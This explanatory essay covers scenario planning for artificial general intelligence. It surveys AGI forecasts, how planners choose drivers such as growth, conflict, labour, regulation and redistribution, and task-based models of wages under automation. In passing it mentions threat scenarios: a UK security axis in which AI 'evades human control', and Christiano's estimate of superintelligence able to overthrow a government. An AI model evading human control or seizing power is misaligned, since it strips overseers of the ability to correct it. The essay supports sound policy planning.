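# Building scenarios for artificial general intelligence: growth, conflict, labour, regulation and redistribution

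## What scenarios are for, and why planners write them for AGI

Scenario planning is a way to prepare for a future that nobody can predict reliably. Planners write several contrasting descriptions of the future and check how a policy, investment or strategy would fare in each. Armies, oil companies and governments have used the method since the mid-twentieth century. In recent years, organisations including the UK Government Office for Science, the World Economic Forum and the American policy research institute RAND have applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level.

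A small example can illustrate the vocabulary of scenario planning. Suppose a woman who wants to open a café must sign a ten-year lease. The city has talked for years about running a tram down the street, and the office block opposite is half empty. A *forecast* attaches a probability or a date to an outcome, such as a 60% chance that trams will run by 2030. A *scenario* is a coherent description of one possible future, written to test plans rather than to predict. In her first scenario, the tram opens, the offices fill, rents double and a coffee chain moves in next door. In the second, the roadworks never end and the offices stay empty. In the third, there is no tram and developers turn the offices into flats. The tram and the offices are her *drivers*, the factors she varies between scenarios. Together the three scenarios make a *scenario set*, a small group meant to be used side by side.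 They can be useful even if she thinks none of them is likely, because comparing them lets her see that she could stay in business in all three with a break clause in her lease, while the cheaper lease without one would ruin her during the roadworks.

She doesn't know exactly how many wet days June will bring, but she can estimate the number from weather records and budget for it. The tram's effect is harder to predict. She thinks it will bring customers to the street, her landlord thinks it will carry them past it to the centre, and no record of comparable streets shows who is right. Planners call this *deep uncertainty*, meaning that people do not know, or cannot agree on, the model or the probabilities.

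### Where the method came from

Most histories of scenario planning begin with Herman Kahn, who worked for the US military at RAND in the 1950s. Kahn described possible wars, including nuclear ones, in stories written as if by people living in the future, which he called scenarios. He founded the Hudson Institute in 1961 and applied the technique to social change and public policy.

Pierre Wack brought scenario planning into business at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, where from 1971 he built scenarios to change what managers assumed about the outside world before they chose a strategy. The oil shock of 1973 supported his case, since companies that had planned on a straight-line continuation of the past lost heavily. Peter Schwartz, who later led Shell's scenario team, co-founded the Global Business Network in 1987. This consultancy taught the method to companies and governments well beyond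 the oil industry. The evidence that the method improves decisions is weaker than its popularity suggests, since much of it is anecdotal and comes mostly from Shell.

### What AGI means, and how the wording moves the date

The definition of AGI given above is close to the one in OpenAI's founding charter. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of methods for forecasting AGI, mainly uses the same definition. (Language models drafted most of the review's text; the researchers directed, checked and revised it.) The review also lists several rival definitions. One compares AI with the best human professionals instead of typical ones, and another scores it on a battery of psychological tests. A third, usually called "transformative AI", requires an economic or social change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution,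 which forecasters often translate into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Defining AGI by explosive growth rules out scenarios in which AGI arrives and growth stays modest, which are among those a finance ministry most needs to consider.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the wording of a forecasting question matters. It reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another was about "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do the same for every occupation. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged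 the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047 for every task and in 2116 for every occupation.

An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, or very nearly. Yet the survey's dates for these two milestones are 69 years apart. Both questions carried the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", which rules out Sarma and colleagues' explanation that full automation comes later because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap but suspect a framing effect. One possible cause is the order of the questions, since respondents had to think about surgeons, truck drivers and others, and then name an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, before they dated full automation.

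Even when the definition is fixed, the forecast date changes with the way the question is asked. Half of the respondents named the year by which a given probability would be reached, and half gave a probability for a given year. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's answers placed the 50% point 17 years away, and the second group's placed it 34 years away. The 2047 date that a planner might take from this survey therefore depends a good deal on the questionnaire's design.

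### How far apart informed people are in 2026

That survey is three years old, and AI has advanced a lot since. Newer forecasts have not converged. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the results of a panel polled in April and May 2026. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's superforecasters as mostly people who finished a year of a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament in the top 2% for accuracy. For the panel, AGI means a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human. This definition requires a higher level of performance than "most work at human level", but it leaves out physical labour.

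The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert put the chance at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters put the 50% point at 2047. Because these dates are conditional, the typical expert's overall chance of AGI by 2050 was roughly 40% (80% of 50%).

By November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thought 2027 plausible. Patel (2026) writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. He changed his mind because AI had gone within about three years from unreliable addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems with a million-dollar reward.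 He argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI does best, because researchers can get far by persisting and combining known ideas, and experiments show what works. Once AI can do that research, he expects it to make many years' worth of progress in one year.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts this last step. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a conversation that Patel hosted two weeks later, Erdil described the disputed mechanism as a loop. Better AI uses a fixed stock of computing power more efficiently to improve AI, and the improved AI does the same, for long enough to deliver something like ten years of progress in six months. He put the chance of this within three years at 10 to 20%, while his opponent Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the scenario *AI 2027*, put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Patel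 reports a more extreme forecast from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a one in three chance, if nobody slows down, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, 2026).

According to Patel, the evaluation organisation METR spent three months inside the AI company Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year before, probably mostly because of AI. That is a large effect, but fitting ten years of progress into six months would require a twentyfold speedup, so METR's finding is consistent with both men's views.

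Individual forecasters also change their minds. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their predicted dates for AGI later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. An agency that had based its plans on those dates would have had to revise the plans twice in under two years.

### What a forecast can do for a planner

Because of this kind of disagreement, Sarma and colleagues conclude that planners should use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than optimise around a single date. They first question how reliable the forecasts are. AGI has not arrived, so nobody has a track record of predicting it, and skill on short, well-defined questions may not carry over to a vague and distant one. AI researchers lack training in forecasting, superforecasters lack knowledge of the technology, and planners have no data on how to weight the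 two groups. Past experts tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they were asked, and the 2047 answer, given in 2023, fits that pattern. A confident early forecast also attracts money and talent, which may bring AGI forward.

Forecasts still have some value, and Sarma and colleagues rate how robust different kinds are. They give high ratings to trends in computing power and capital investment, and to the general movement of estimates towards earlier dates. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, for example, the median date for a fairly undemanding version of AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Sarma and colleagues give specific dates a low rating, and rate forecasts of economic impact no higher.

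The second part of the argument is an analogy with defence. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how probable it is. They pick contingencies that are plausible, consequential and demanding, especially where preparation is lacking, and work out responses. On this view, forecasts of AGI help to decide which futures deserve the same treatment. An official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening cannot tell whether a particular policy would raise or lower that chance. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how a timeline would shift under a different level of investment, and want agencies to agree in advance on triggers for reassessing their plans.

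Forecasters reasonably object that a scenario without a probability cannot guide spending. Suppose a ministry can spend £1 billion on a programme that averts £20 billion of harm if AI overtakes every human expert before 2029, and achieves nothing otherwise. The programme is worth its cost if the probability of that happening is above 5%. A vivid scenario shows the ministry what the harm would look like, but not whether it is likely enough to justify the spending. Defence budgets also depend on judgements about likelihood, even if no one writes them down, as when a ministry buys ships instead of tanks.

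Sarma and colleagues partly concede the point, acknowledging that money spent on speculative futures is not available for present problems and that appeals to catastrophe can justify almost any amount of precaution. They therefore favour measures that are worth having on any timeline, such as technical expertise inside government and the capacity to evaluate AI systems. This justifies a good part of the budget, but not measures that are useful only if AGI comes early, and the forecaster seems to be right about those.

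The probability need not be precise, however. In the example, Erdil's 10 to 20% and Kokotajlo's 50% both exceed the 5% threshold, so the ministry can go ahead without deciding who is right. If the programme averted only £3 billion, the threshold would rise to 33%, which lies between their estimates, and the decision would depend on whose estimate the ministry accepted. Planners can often use rough forecasts to tell which spending decisions depend on the date.

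### From a date to a set of drivers

Knowing exactly when AGI will arrive would still leave most of a planner's questions unanswered. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. So a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. The size of the effect is as uncertain as its timing. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute panel gave, on average, a 35% chance that AI's importance by 2040 will rank with that of electricity, a 24% chance that it will rank with agriculture, and an 11% chance that it will rank with the rise of humans.

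Scenario sets for AGI therefore vary the conditions around its arrival, and five drivers account for much of the difference between them. Economic growth is how fast output rises once AI can do most work, which might be barely faster than today or many times faster. Geopolitical conflict covers relations between states, above all the United States and China, and ranges from agreed limits on AI to an open struggle over it. The labour driver is whether AI substitutes for workers by taking over their tasks or complements them by making their remaining tasks more valuable. Regulation is how strictly governments control the building and use of AI systems. Redistribution is how far taxes, public payments or shared ownership spread the gains beyond the people who own the technology.

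## Choosing the drivers and fixing their ends

Growth, conflict, labour, regulation and redistribution are five of many factors that could shape a world with AGI. Others include computing power, public opinion, cybersecurity and the price of electricity. A dozen such factors, with only two values each, would produce 4,096 possible futures, so planners shorten the list before writing any scenarios. They collect candidates, rank them by importance and uncertainty, and remove those that mostly follow from others. For each remaining driver, they describe what an observer would see at either end of its range.

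### Ranking the candidates

*The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a UK Government Office for Science manual for civil servants, describes the early steps as a two-hour workshop. Participants list political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental drivers of change. They word each one to show its direction, for example "Sustained economic growth in China" rather than "The Economy". They then map the drivers by importance and certainty. Important drivers that are fairly certain need action now, while those that are important but uncertain, called *critical uncertainties*, go forward to the scenarios.

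The woman opening the café could sort her list this way. A rise in the minimum wage matters a lot to her, but parliament has already passed it, so she can include it in every budget. The tram matters just as much, but its outcome is uncertain, so she needs scenarios for it.

Importance is a matter of judgement, but planners can make that judgement less arbitrary. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) tells its teams to consider whether an outcome could affect large populations or critical systems, and whether it could set off changes elsewhere. Planners also have to judge carefully how certain each trend is. For its first set of AI scenarios, written in 2023 and published as *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the Government Office for Science treated several trends as nearly settled, including that the most advanced models would keep improving for a few years and that AI would worsen existing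 harms such as disinformation. The office assumed these trends in all five scenarios and varied other factors.

### Yes-or-no tests

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, built its scenario set *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* between August 2024 and April 2025. It started with 25 "parameters", its word for drivers, although its tables list only 22. Each had to be relevant to decisions, so that a change in it could, for example, redirect billions in AI investment or reshape an international agreement. CFG then kept the nine it judged most causally independent of one another and wrote a yes-or-no test for each. One test concerns open-weight models, which anyone can run and modify because their developers publish the trained weights.

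| Parameter | The answer is yes if... |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI agents reliably complete well-defined mental tasks of more than five steps that are common in low-to-average-paid jobs, and roughly match humans on tests of agency |
| Automated AI research and development | AI agents can speed up the whole process at least threefold, whether or not anyone uses them to do so |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards prevent misuse that would kill over a million people, cause over 100 billion in economic damage or shift election results by over 3% |
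| Scalable alignment | Developers know a method that reliably gives AI systems their goals, even when humans can no longer judge the systems' work accurately |
| Narrow US lead over China | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download at least one model trained with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations |
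| Escalating US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched big projects, such as investments above $10 billion, to win a decisive strategic advantage through AI |
| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, are bound by limits on developing the most powerful models |

CFG calls a factor *upstream* if it matters mainly because it changes the odds of something in this table. For example, a safety agreement would become more likely after a public backlash, which CFG defines as over 70% of people in the US, Europe and China wanting AI progress to stop. A global recession would make automated AI research less likely this decade, because developers would find it harder to raise money. A *downstream* factor mostly results from the others. CFG classes job loss as downstream because it considers it largely a consequence of how autonomously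 AI systems can work. The threshold for job loss is US unemployment at least five percentage points above its baseline because of AI.

Planners have a fairly clear reason to leave out downstream factors, since varying both a cause and its effect produces many scenarios that make no sense. The case for leaving out upstream factors is weaker, because if drivers only had to be independent of one another, causes would be better choices than effects. A recession can start for reasons unrelated to AI, whereas a safety agreement may depend on public opinion, accidents and elections. One defence of leaving out upstream factors is that policymakers face much the same decisions under a safety agreement, whatever brought it about.

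Dropping upstream factors as drivers works less well for Taiwan. CFG classes a Chinese invasion or blockade of the island as upstream because it would disrupt the supply of AI chips and worsen the US–China rivalry, but a European government would also need a plan for the blockade itself. Planners can drop a factor as a driver and still use it in the plot, as CFG does with an invasion of Taiwan in its scenario *Hot War*.

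The nine parameters are also not fully independent. CFG assumes that the two governments would not race in this way unless AI could automate AI research, and it expects large-scale misuse to affect the chances of both a race and an agreement. It later dealt with these links by removing combinations of answers that did not fit together.

Thresholds make the tests easier to check, but they also make small slips in wording matter more. CFG later describes the narrow US lead as *at least* a year, which turns every yes into a no. Thresholds also hide differences of degree. An economy with AI-related unemployment 4.9 points above the baseline fails the job-loss test, as does one where nobody has lost a job to AI.

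The tests also go out of date. One of the upstream factors was the US presidential election of November 2024, which took place before the scenarios were published. Another discarded parameter, rapid uptake of AI, required more than a billion weekly users. According to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), ChatGPT alone had around 800 million by late 2025.

### Scales with two ends

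In 2023, the Government Office for Science shortened its list by grouping 27 smaller uncertainties into five critical ones: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and geopolitical context. Grouping keeps every uncertainty on the list, but it puts uncertainties that can change independently on the same axis.

The 2023 axis for use is an example of the problem. At its upper end, AI was part of many daily routines, companies told customers where they used it, and the government consulted the public, all of which contributed to a positive view of AI. The axis could not easily represent a future in which AI was heavily used but the public was hostile to it. The office's description of this uncertainty also covered AI's effect on jobs, but neither end of the axis mentioned jobs.

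After peer review, the Government Office for Science revised the list of critical uncertainties for its 2026 scenarios. It made labour displacement a sixth uncertainty, so that planners would not confuse how widely people use AI with what AI does to employment. It also moved constraints such as computing power into capability, where they have a more direct effect. Each axis now runs from 1 to 5, with a description of the world in 2030 at each end.

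| Axis | At 1 | At 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Constraints slow progress. AI automates many digital tasks but struggles with longer, open-ended ones and is not fully reliable | Progress accelerates. AI outperforms experts in nearly all mental abilities, learns from mistakes and produces breakthroughs |
| Distribution and model access | A few companies and countries monopolise the most advanced AI. Closed models far outperform open ones, and high costs limit public access | Many companies and countries compete at the frontier. Open and closed models are similarly capable, and everyone can afford them |
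| Security | AI often behaves in unintended ways and evades human control. Malfunctions and malicious use are severe and widespread | AI behaves as intended and stays under human control. Malfunctions and malicious use are rarer and less severe |
| Adoption | People and businesses use AI regularly, but mainly for certain tasks and sectors, and they limit its autonomy | AI is present throughout business and daily life, with extensive access and autonomy |
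| Labour displacement | AI mainly complements workers. It replaces some roles and creates many new ones | AI mainly substitutes for workers. It replaces large numbers of them and creates fewer new roles |
| Global cooperation | Rivalry over powerful, militarised AI drives conflict and fragmentation. Supply chains suffer disruption | Competition and militarisation continue, but nations agree on shared standards. Supply chains are relatively stable |

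Scores of 1 and 5 mark the ends of the range that the Government Office for Science considers plausible for 2030, though the world could in principle fall outside it. A score of 1 for capability still means AI substantially more capable than the systems of 2026, and a 1 for adoption still means widespread use, because so many people already use AI. A score of 5 for security allows for some malicious use, since nobody could prevent all of it.

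The ends depend on the starting point, so they move from one edition to the next. In the 2023 set, the lower end of capability was a system that answered prompts under human oversight. The 2026 edition describes agents that already plan and carry out long tasks with little human help. It cites METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that AI could complete about half the time, which grew from around four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. AI had passed the old lower end within three years, so a department that tested a policy against "low capability" in 2023 would have to test it again.

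A five-point scale lets a planner distinguish mild job losses from none, which CFG's test does not, but it requires more judgement. If allies agreed on safety standards while a war cut off the supply of chips, the agreement would belong near the top of the global cooperation axis and the war's disruption near the bottom. A score of 3 would describe neither. With yes-or-no tests, a planner could record the two separately.

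### Is job loss a driver?

CFG treats job loss as a consequence of AI's autonomy, while the Government Office for Science now gives labour displacement its own axis. The two organisations disagree about whether a planner who knew how capable AI had become would also know what had happened to employment.

If two of the British scenarios are both plausible, AI capability alone cannot determine the effect on employment. In both *Augmented Growth* and *Transformation Economy*, AI can automate most of what a remote worker does. In *Augmented Growth*, people stay involved in most tasks, most firms use AI to produce more with the staff they have, and unemployment remains stable. In *Transformation Economy*, most firms automate many of the roles that people can do remotely, and unemployment reaches recession levels.

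An analyst at CFG could reply that the Government Office for Science has given reasons for the difference. In *Augmented Growth*, legal limits, social expectations and a shortage of computing power hold automation back. On this view, these three are the real drivers, and the labour axis only shows their combined effect.

In *Structural Analysis with the MICMAC Method & Actors' Strategy with MACTOR Method*, Arcade, Godet and colleagues describe a formal way for planners to examine such disputes. A group of up to 12 people scores the direct influence of every variable on every other, usually from 1 for weak to 3 for strong, with a blank for none. For 70 variables, that takes almost 5,000 judgements. The scores form a matrix in which a variable's row sum measures its influence and its column sum measures its dependence. Variables with high influence and low dependence make good drivers, while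 those with low influence and high dependence are results. *Relay* variables score high on both, because they respond to changes and pass them on.

Direct scores can mislead because they omit indirect effects. Suppose chip supply affects AI capability, capability affects adoption and military rivalry, and adoption affects job loss. Chip supply eventually affects all four other variables and capability affects only three, but capability scores higher because it has two direct effects and chip supply has one.

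The MICMAC method finds such indirect effects by multiplying the matrix by itself. If the matrix *A* has a 1 wherever one variable directly affects another and a 0 elsewhere, then the entry in row *i* and column *j* of *A*ⁿ is the number of *n*-step paths from variable *i* to variable *j*. In a study of an African country with 65 variables, this calculation moved the variable "results of development aid" from tenth to third place in the ranking. Arcade and colleagues admit that about 80% of what a group learns this way only confirms what it already thought, and they see the main value in the other 20%.

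In the chip example, job loss is purely a result, which is how CFG would classify it. But if displaced workers vote for parties that restrict the use of AI, job loss also affects adoption. The British scenarios contain the beginnings of this loop, since populist parties campaign against AI in *Transformation Economy*. The loop makes job loss a relay variable, which a planner could reasonably treat as either a driver or a result.

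Some of the disagreement also comes from definitions. CFG's test measures unemployment, whereas the British axis runs from complementarity to substitution. Substitution could push wages down without raising unemployment much, if the people it displaces take worse jobs. For a ministry planning for the labour market, it seems best to vary the balance between substitution and complementarity as the driver and treat unemployment and wages as results. Leaving jobs out matters less for CFG's purpose, which was to inform decisions about how countries govern AI development.

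### Drivers, levers and results

Neither organisation made economic growth an axis. In the British scenarios growth is an outcome. AI adds very little to it in *Slow Burn* and brings back the growth rates of the early 2000s in *Augmented Growth*. CFG's list includes the economy only as a possible recession that would cut AI developers' funding. But *The Futures Toolkit* describes scenarios the Government Office for Science built about how British society might change on the way to net zero emissions, and one of their two axes ran from low to high "growth and tech progress". Those planners were studying energy use and emissions, and growth was one of the causes.

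A scheme called XLRM helps to sort out such cases. It comes from robust decision-making, a method for finding policies that do reasonably well across many possible futures, which analysts have applied to water supply, energy and coastal planning at RAND. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert and two colleagues at RAND used the scheme to divide everything relevant to a decision into four groups:

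- **X, outside uncertainties:** factors that matter to the outcome but that the decision-maker does not control.
- **L, policy levers:** actions that the decision-maker could take in the near term.
- **R, relationships:** the ways in which the factors affect one another, often written as a computer model.
- **M, measures:** the standards by which people judge how good an outcome is.

The results depend on outside events and on the decision-maker's own actions, or M = R(X, L). For the café owner, the tram and the offices are outside uncertainties, and the break clause in her lease is a lever. The effect of a tram on passing trade is a relationship, the one she and her landlord disagree about. Her measure is whether the café stays open. For the city council, however, the tram is a lever, so a planner has to say whose decision it is before sorting anything.

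The RAND study of economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century treats growth as both an outside uncertainty and a measure. The uncertainty is how fast the economy would grow without environmental damage or policies to prevent it. The measure is how much income per head improves once the model includes the damage and the policies.

The same distinction applies to AGI. Suppose AI would add three percentage points to annual growth if nothing got in the way, but a conflict over chips would take away one point and a licensing system for AI models another half. The driver is three points and the result is one and a half. If a ministry wrote "AI adds three points to growth" into a scenario as the final outcome, it could not use that scenario to find out how much growth licensing takes away, because the outcome would already be fixed.

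The five drivers can be sorted in the same way, once for a national government and once for a firm.

| Driver | For a national government | For a firm |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | Outside uncertainty before the effects of policy, measure after them | Outside uncertainty |
| Geopolitical conflict | Mostly an outside uncertainty, though the US and China have levers of their own | Outside uncertainty |
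| Labour | Substitution or complementarity is an outside uncertainty that policy can influence; jobs and wages are measures | Lever for its own staff, outside uncertainty for the wider economy |
| Regulation | Lever at home, outside uncertainty abroad | Outside uncertainty |
| Redistribution | Lever | Outside uncertainty |

A firm deciding where to build a data centre can use strict and loose regulation as the two ends of an axis. An investor can do the same with high and low taxes on the profits from AI. But a finance ministry that did this with its own taxes would confuse what might happen to it with what it might choose. The Government Office for Science avoids this problem by writing *policy-off* scenarios, which leave out any new action by the UK government. The scenarios still include other countries' policies, and shared international standards help define the upper end of their cooperation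 axis.

Some drivers are partly levers and partly outside uncertainties. No European government could bring about the safety agreement on CFG's list by itself, but each could make it more or less likely. Whether a driver is a lever can also change over time. RAND counted the values and abilities of future decision-makers among the outside uncertainties, because today's officials can influence their successors but can't make their decisions for them. A government that can set its own AI rules this year therefore still needs a scenario in which the next government repeals them.

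## Labour: whether AI replaces workers or complements them

Suppose the café owner buys a second espresso machine. Somebody has to work it, so a barista becomes more useful to her, and the machine complements labour. If she buys a self-service machine instead, customers serve themselves and she needs one fewer barista, so the machine substitutes for labour. AI will do both, and a planner placing a scenario on the labour axis needs to know how the balance between them affects wages.

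Economists use the *elasticity of substitution* to measure how easily one input can replace another. At an elasticity of 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the cost of machines leads firms to use 2% more machines per worker. At an elasticity of 0.5, they use only 0.5% more, because extra machines are of little use without people to run them.

### A falling share is not a falling wage

A standard formula relates output to machines and labour:

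Y = [aM^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, M is machines, L is labour and a is the weight on machines. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r). In a competitive market the wage equals the output that one more unit of labour would add. The *labour share* is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital.

With a at 0.5 and one unit each of machines and labour, output is 1, the labour share is 50% and the wage is 0.5, whatever the elasticity. Machines then rise to 10 while labour stays at 1. At an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5, so output is (0.5 × √10 + 0.5)² ≈ 2.08² ≈ 4.33. Labour contributes 0.5 of the 2.08 inside the bracket, so its share is 24% and the wage is 24% of 4.33, or 1.04. The same steps give the other rows.

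| | Output | Labour share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit of machines | 1.00 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 10 units, elasticity 0.5 | 1.82 | 91% | 1.65 |
| 10 units, elasticity 2 | 4.33 | 24% | 1.04 |
| 10 units, perfect substitutes | 5.50 | 9% | 0.50 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, workers are the bottleneck and take nearly all the income. The owners of ten machines together earn 0.17, less than the 0.50 that one machine earned before. At an elasticity of 2, the labour share falls by more than half, but the wage doubles because the economy is much larger. Even if machines are perfect substitutes for workers, the wage stays at 0.5 while the economy grows to five and a half times its original size.

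In this formula, extra machines never lower wages, whatever the elasticity, because they never reduce what an extra worker adds. A scenario in which AI lowers wages therefore needs another cause. The formula fixes the weights on machines and labour, which assumes that each keeps doing the same kind of work. That assumption no longer holds when AI takes over tasks from workers.

### When machines take over the tasks

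In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model that transition. They define AGI more strictly than most, as AI that can perform every task a human can. They divide work into very small tasks. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling a theory and reading a student's expression. They then rank the tasks by complexity, which mainly means how much computation a machine needs to perform them. Walking over uneven ground takes far more computation than adding up a column of numbers.

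At any moment there is a frontier somewhere along this ranking. Below it, a machine or a person can do the task, and above it only a person can. The frontier moves up exponentially, as computing power has. Machines and workers are perfect substitutes within an automated task, but the tasks themselves are complements, with an elasticity of 0.5 in the simulations, because output still requires the tasks that machines cannot do. (A later model from the Anthropic Institute, which Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, describe, rests on the same two assumptions.)

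Each advance of the frontier therefore affects wages in two opposing ways. Firms can spread their capital over more tasks, which raises output and makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. But workers also crowd into fewer tasks, which lowers how much one more worker adds to output. Korinek and Suh's equations show how the balance shifts. Again with ten units of capital and one of labour, and with an elasticity of 0.5, they give the following output and wages, as multiples of their levels with nothing automated.

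| Tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

With ten units of capital for every unit of labour, wages more than quadruple as automation spreads, peaking when machines can do about 70% of tasks. Wages then fall, and the whole gain is lost when 9% of tasks still require humans. At that point, there are ten automated tasks for every human one, the same as the ratio of capital to labour. Beyond it, firms have more workers than the human-only tasks need, so they assign the surplus to tasks machines can also do, and competition lowers everyone's pay to the return on a unit of capital. In general, labour stops being scarce once Φ/(1 − Φ) reaches K/L, where Φ is the automated share of tasks and K/L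 is capital per worker.

The table holds capital fixed, but in reality it would grow. Automation raises the return on capital, so investors build more of it, and the extra capital makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. If there are always some tasks that only humans can do, the outcome depends on how fast machines take them over. With the parameters they chose, wages grow fastest when machines take over about 9% of the remaining human tasks each year. Above 18% a year, capital grows too slowly to keep up, and wages eventually fall to the machine's level and stay there.

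### Never, in twenty years or in five

It is an open question whether people will run out of tasks that machines can't do. If the complexity of human work has no upper limit, automation keeps pushing people towards harder tasks indefinitely, which is roughly what has happened since the Industrial Revolution. If instead the brain is a finite computing device, there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks it can perform, and machines will eventually reach it. Korinek and Suh simulate both cases and a mixture of the two. They took their dates for full automation from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who guessed in May 2023 that AGI was 5 to 20 years away.

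| Scenario | Complexity of human tasks | Full automation | Path of wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Unbounded | Never | Rise by about 2% a year, roughly in line with output |
| Baseline AGI | Bounded | In 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Bounded | In 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Mostly easy to automate, with an unbounded tail | Never | Collapse early, recover from about year 9 |

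The simulations start with a labour share of 66%. With those starting values, wages collapse to a floor of a little over a third of their initial level. Output growth accelerates and settles at 18% a year in the baseline AGI scenario, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

In the "bout of automation" scenario, AI quickly takes over a large block of tasks, perhaps most cognitive work, and wages collapse much as they do in the aggressive scenario. But some tasks remain that machines cannot do or that society does not let them do. Capital keeps accumulating until workers are scarce again, and wages start to rise. AGI in the usual sense need not be able to do every task, so it could lead to this recovery as easily as to a permanent collapse, and the two outcomes would look alike for several years.

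Korinek (2023) had presented the first three scenarios to finance ministries and central banks a little earlier, in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine. He gave each a better than 10% chance and urged policymakers to test their tax systems, safety nets and financial rules against all three. None of the three included a bout of automation, in which wages fall and later recover. A ministry using only those scenarios would have no reason to ask whether it could later wind down its emergency measures.

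These results depend heavily on several assumptions. The wage floor stays flat because the model holds general technology constant. When Korinek and Suh let machines do research as well, technology improves and the floor rises with it, so workers can end up better off even after labour is no longer scarce. By contrast, if some input such as land or minerals is in fixed supply and earns 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and labour ceases to be scarce after 25. Korinek and Suh expect both forces to operate, but the model cannot show which would be stronger.

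The basic model also treats all workers as identical. In a version where workers differ in the most complex task they can perform, the frontier overtakes them one after another. Those still above it earn more and more, while everyone else is paid only what it would cost to use a machine instead. Average wages could then rise for years while most people's fell, so a scenario that gives only the average would miss a decline that matters to a labour ministry.

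### Work that stays human by preference or law

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) argues that comparative advantage does not protect wages. Many economists would object that even if AI is better at everything, people will have a comparative advantage in something, and both sides will gain from specialising. Korinek accepts this, but comparative advantage only guarantees that there are gains from trade. It does not determine how large they are for each side. Horses had a comparative advantage over people before the combustion engine and still have one now, but their economic value collapsed.

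A stronger reason to expect some demand for labour is that people may want a human to do certain things, or the law may require it. Korinek gives eight reasons why work could stay human after AGI, and regards four of them as temporary:

- Companies need time to build and install the machines.
- Some jobs depend on know-how that nobody has written down.
- Customers may not trust a machine yet.
- Current law reserves some roles, including those of judges, legislators and company officers, for natural persons.

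The other four may last longer. Parents may want a person to look after their children because only a person can care about them. Football fans want to watch human players. Many religions require a human to perform their rites. And people may have to remain the judges of whether AI systems follow human values.

Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them would keep wages growing even after machines could do everything. Their rule for when labour is scarce implies that, roughly, tasks reserved for people must make up more than 9% of all tasks when there are ten units of capital per worker, but only a little over 1% when there are a hundred. A small share of reserved tasks might therefore fail to prevent a wage collapse at first but still be large enough for wages to recover once the economy had accumulated more capital, as happens in the bout of automation.

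This calculation probably overstates how well workers would do, because it assumes that people would go on wanting human services almost regardless of price, which Korinek doubts. A family that prefers a human tutor has to give up an increasingly superhuman AI tutor, and the next generation may not share the preference. Doctors and lawyers could become what Korinek calls a "human veneer", passing on an AI's advice and often making it worse when they add their own. There would also be too few jobs like judge or footballer to employ everyone.

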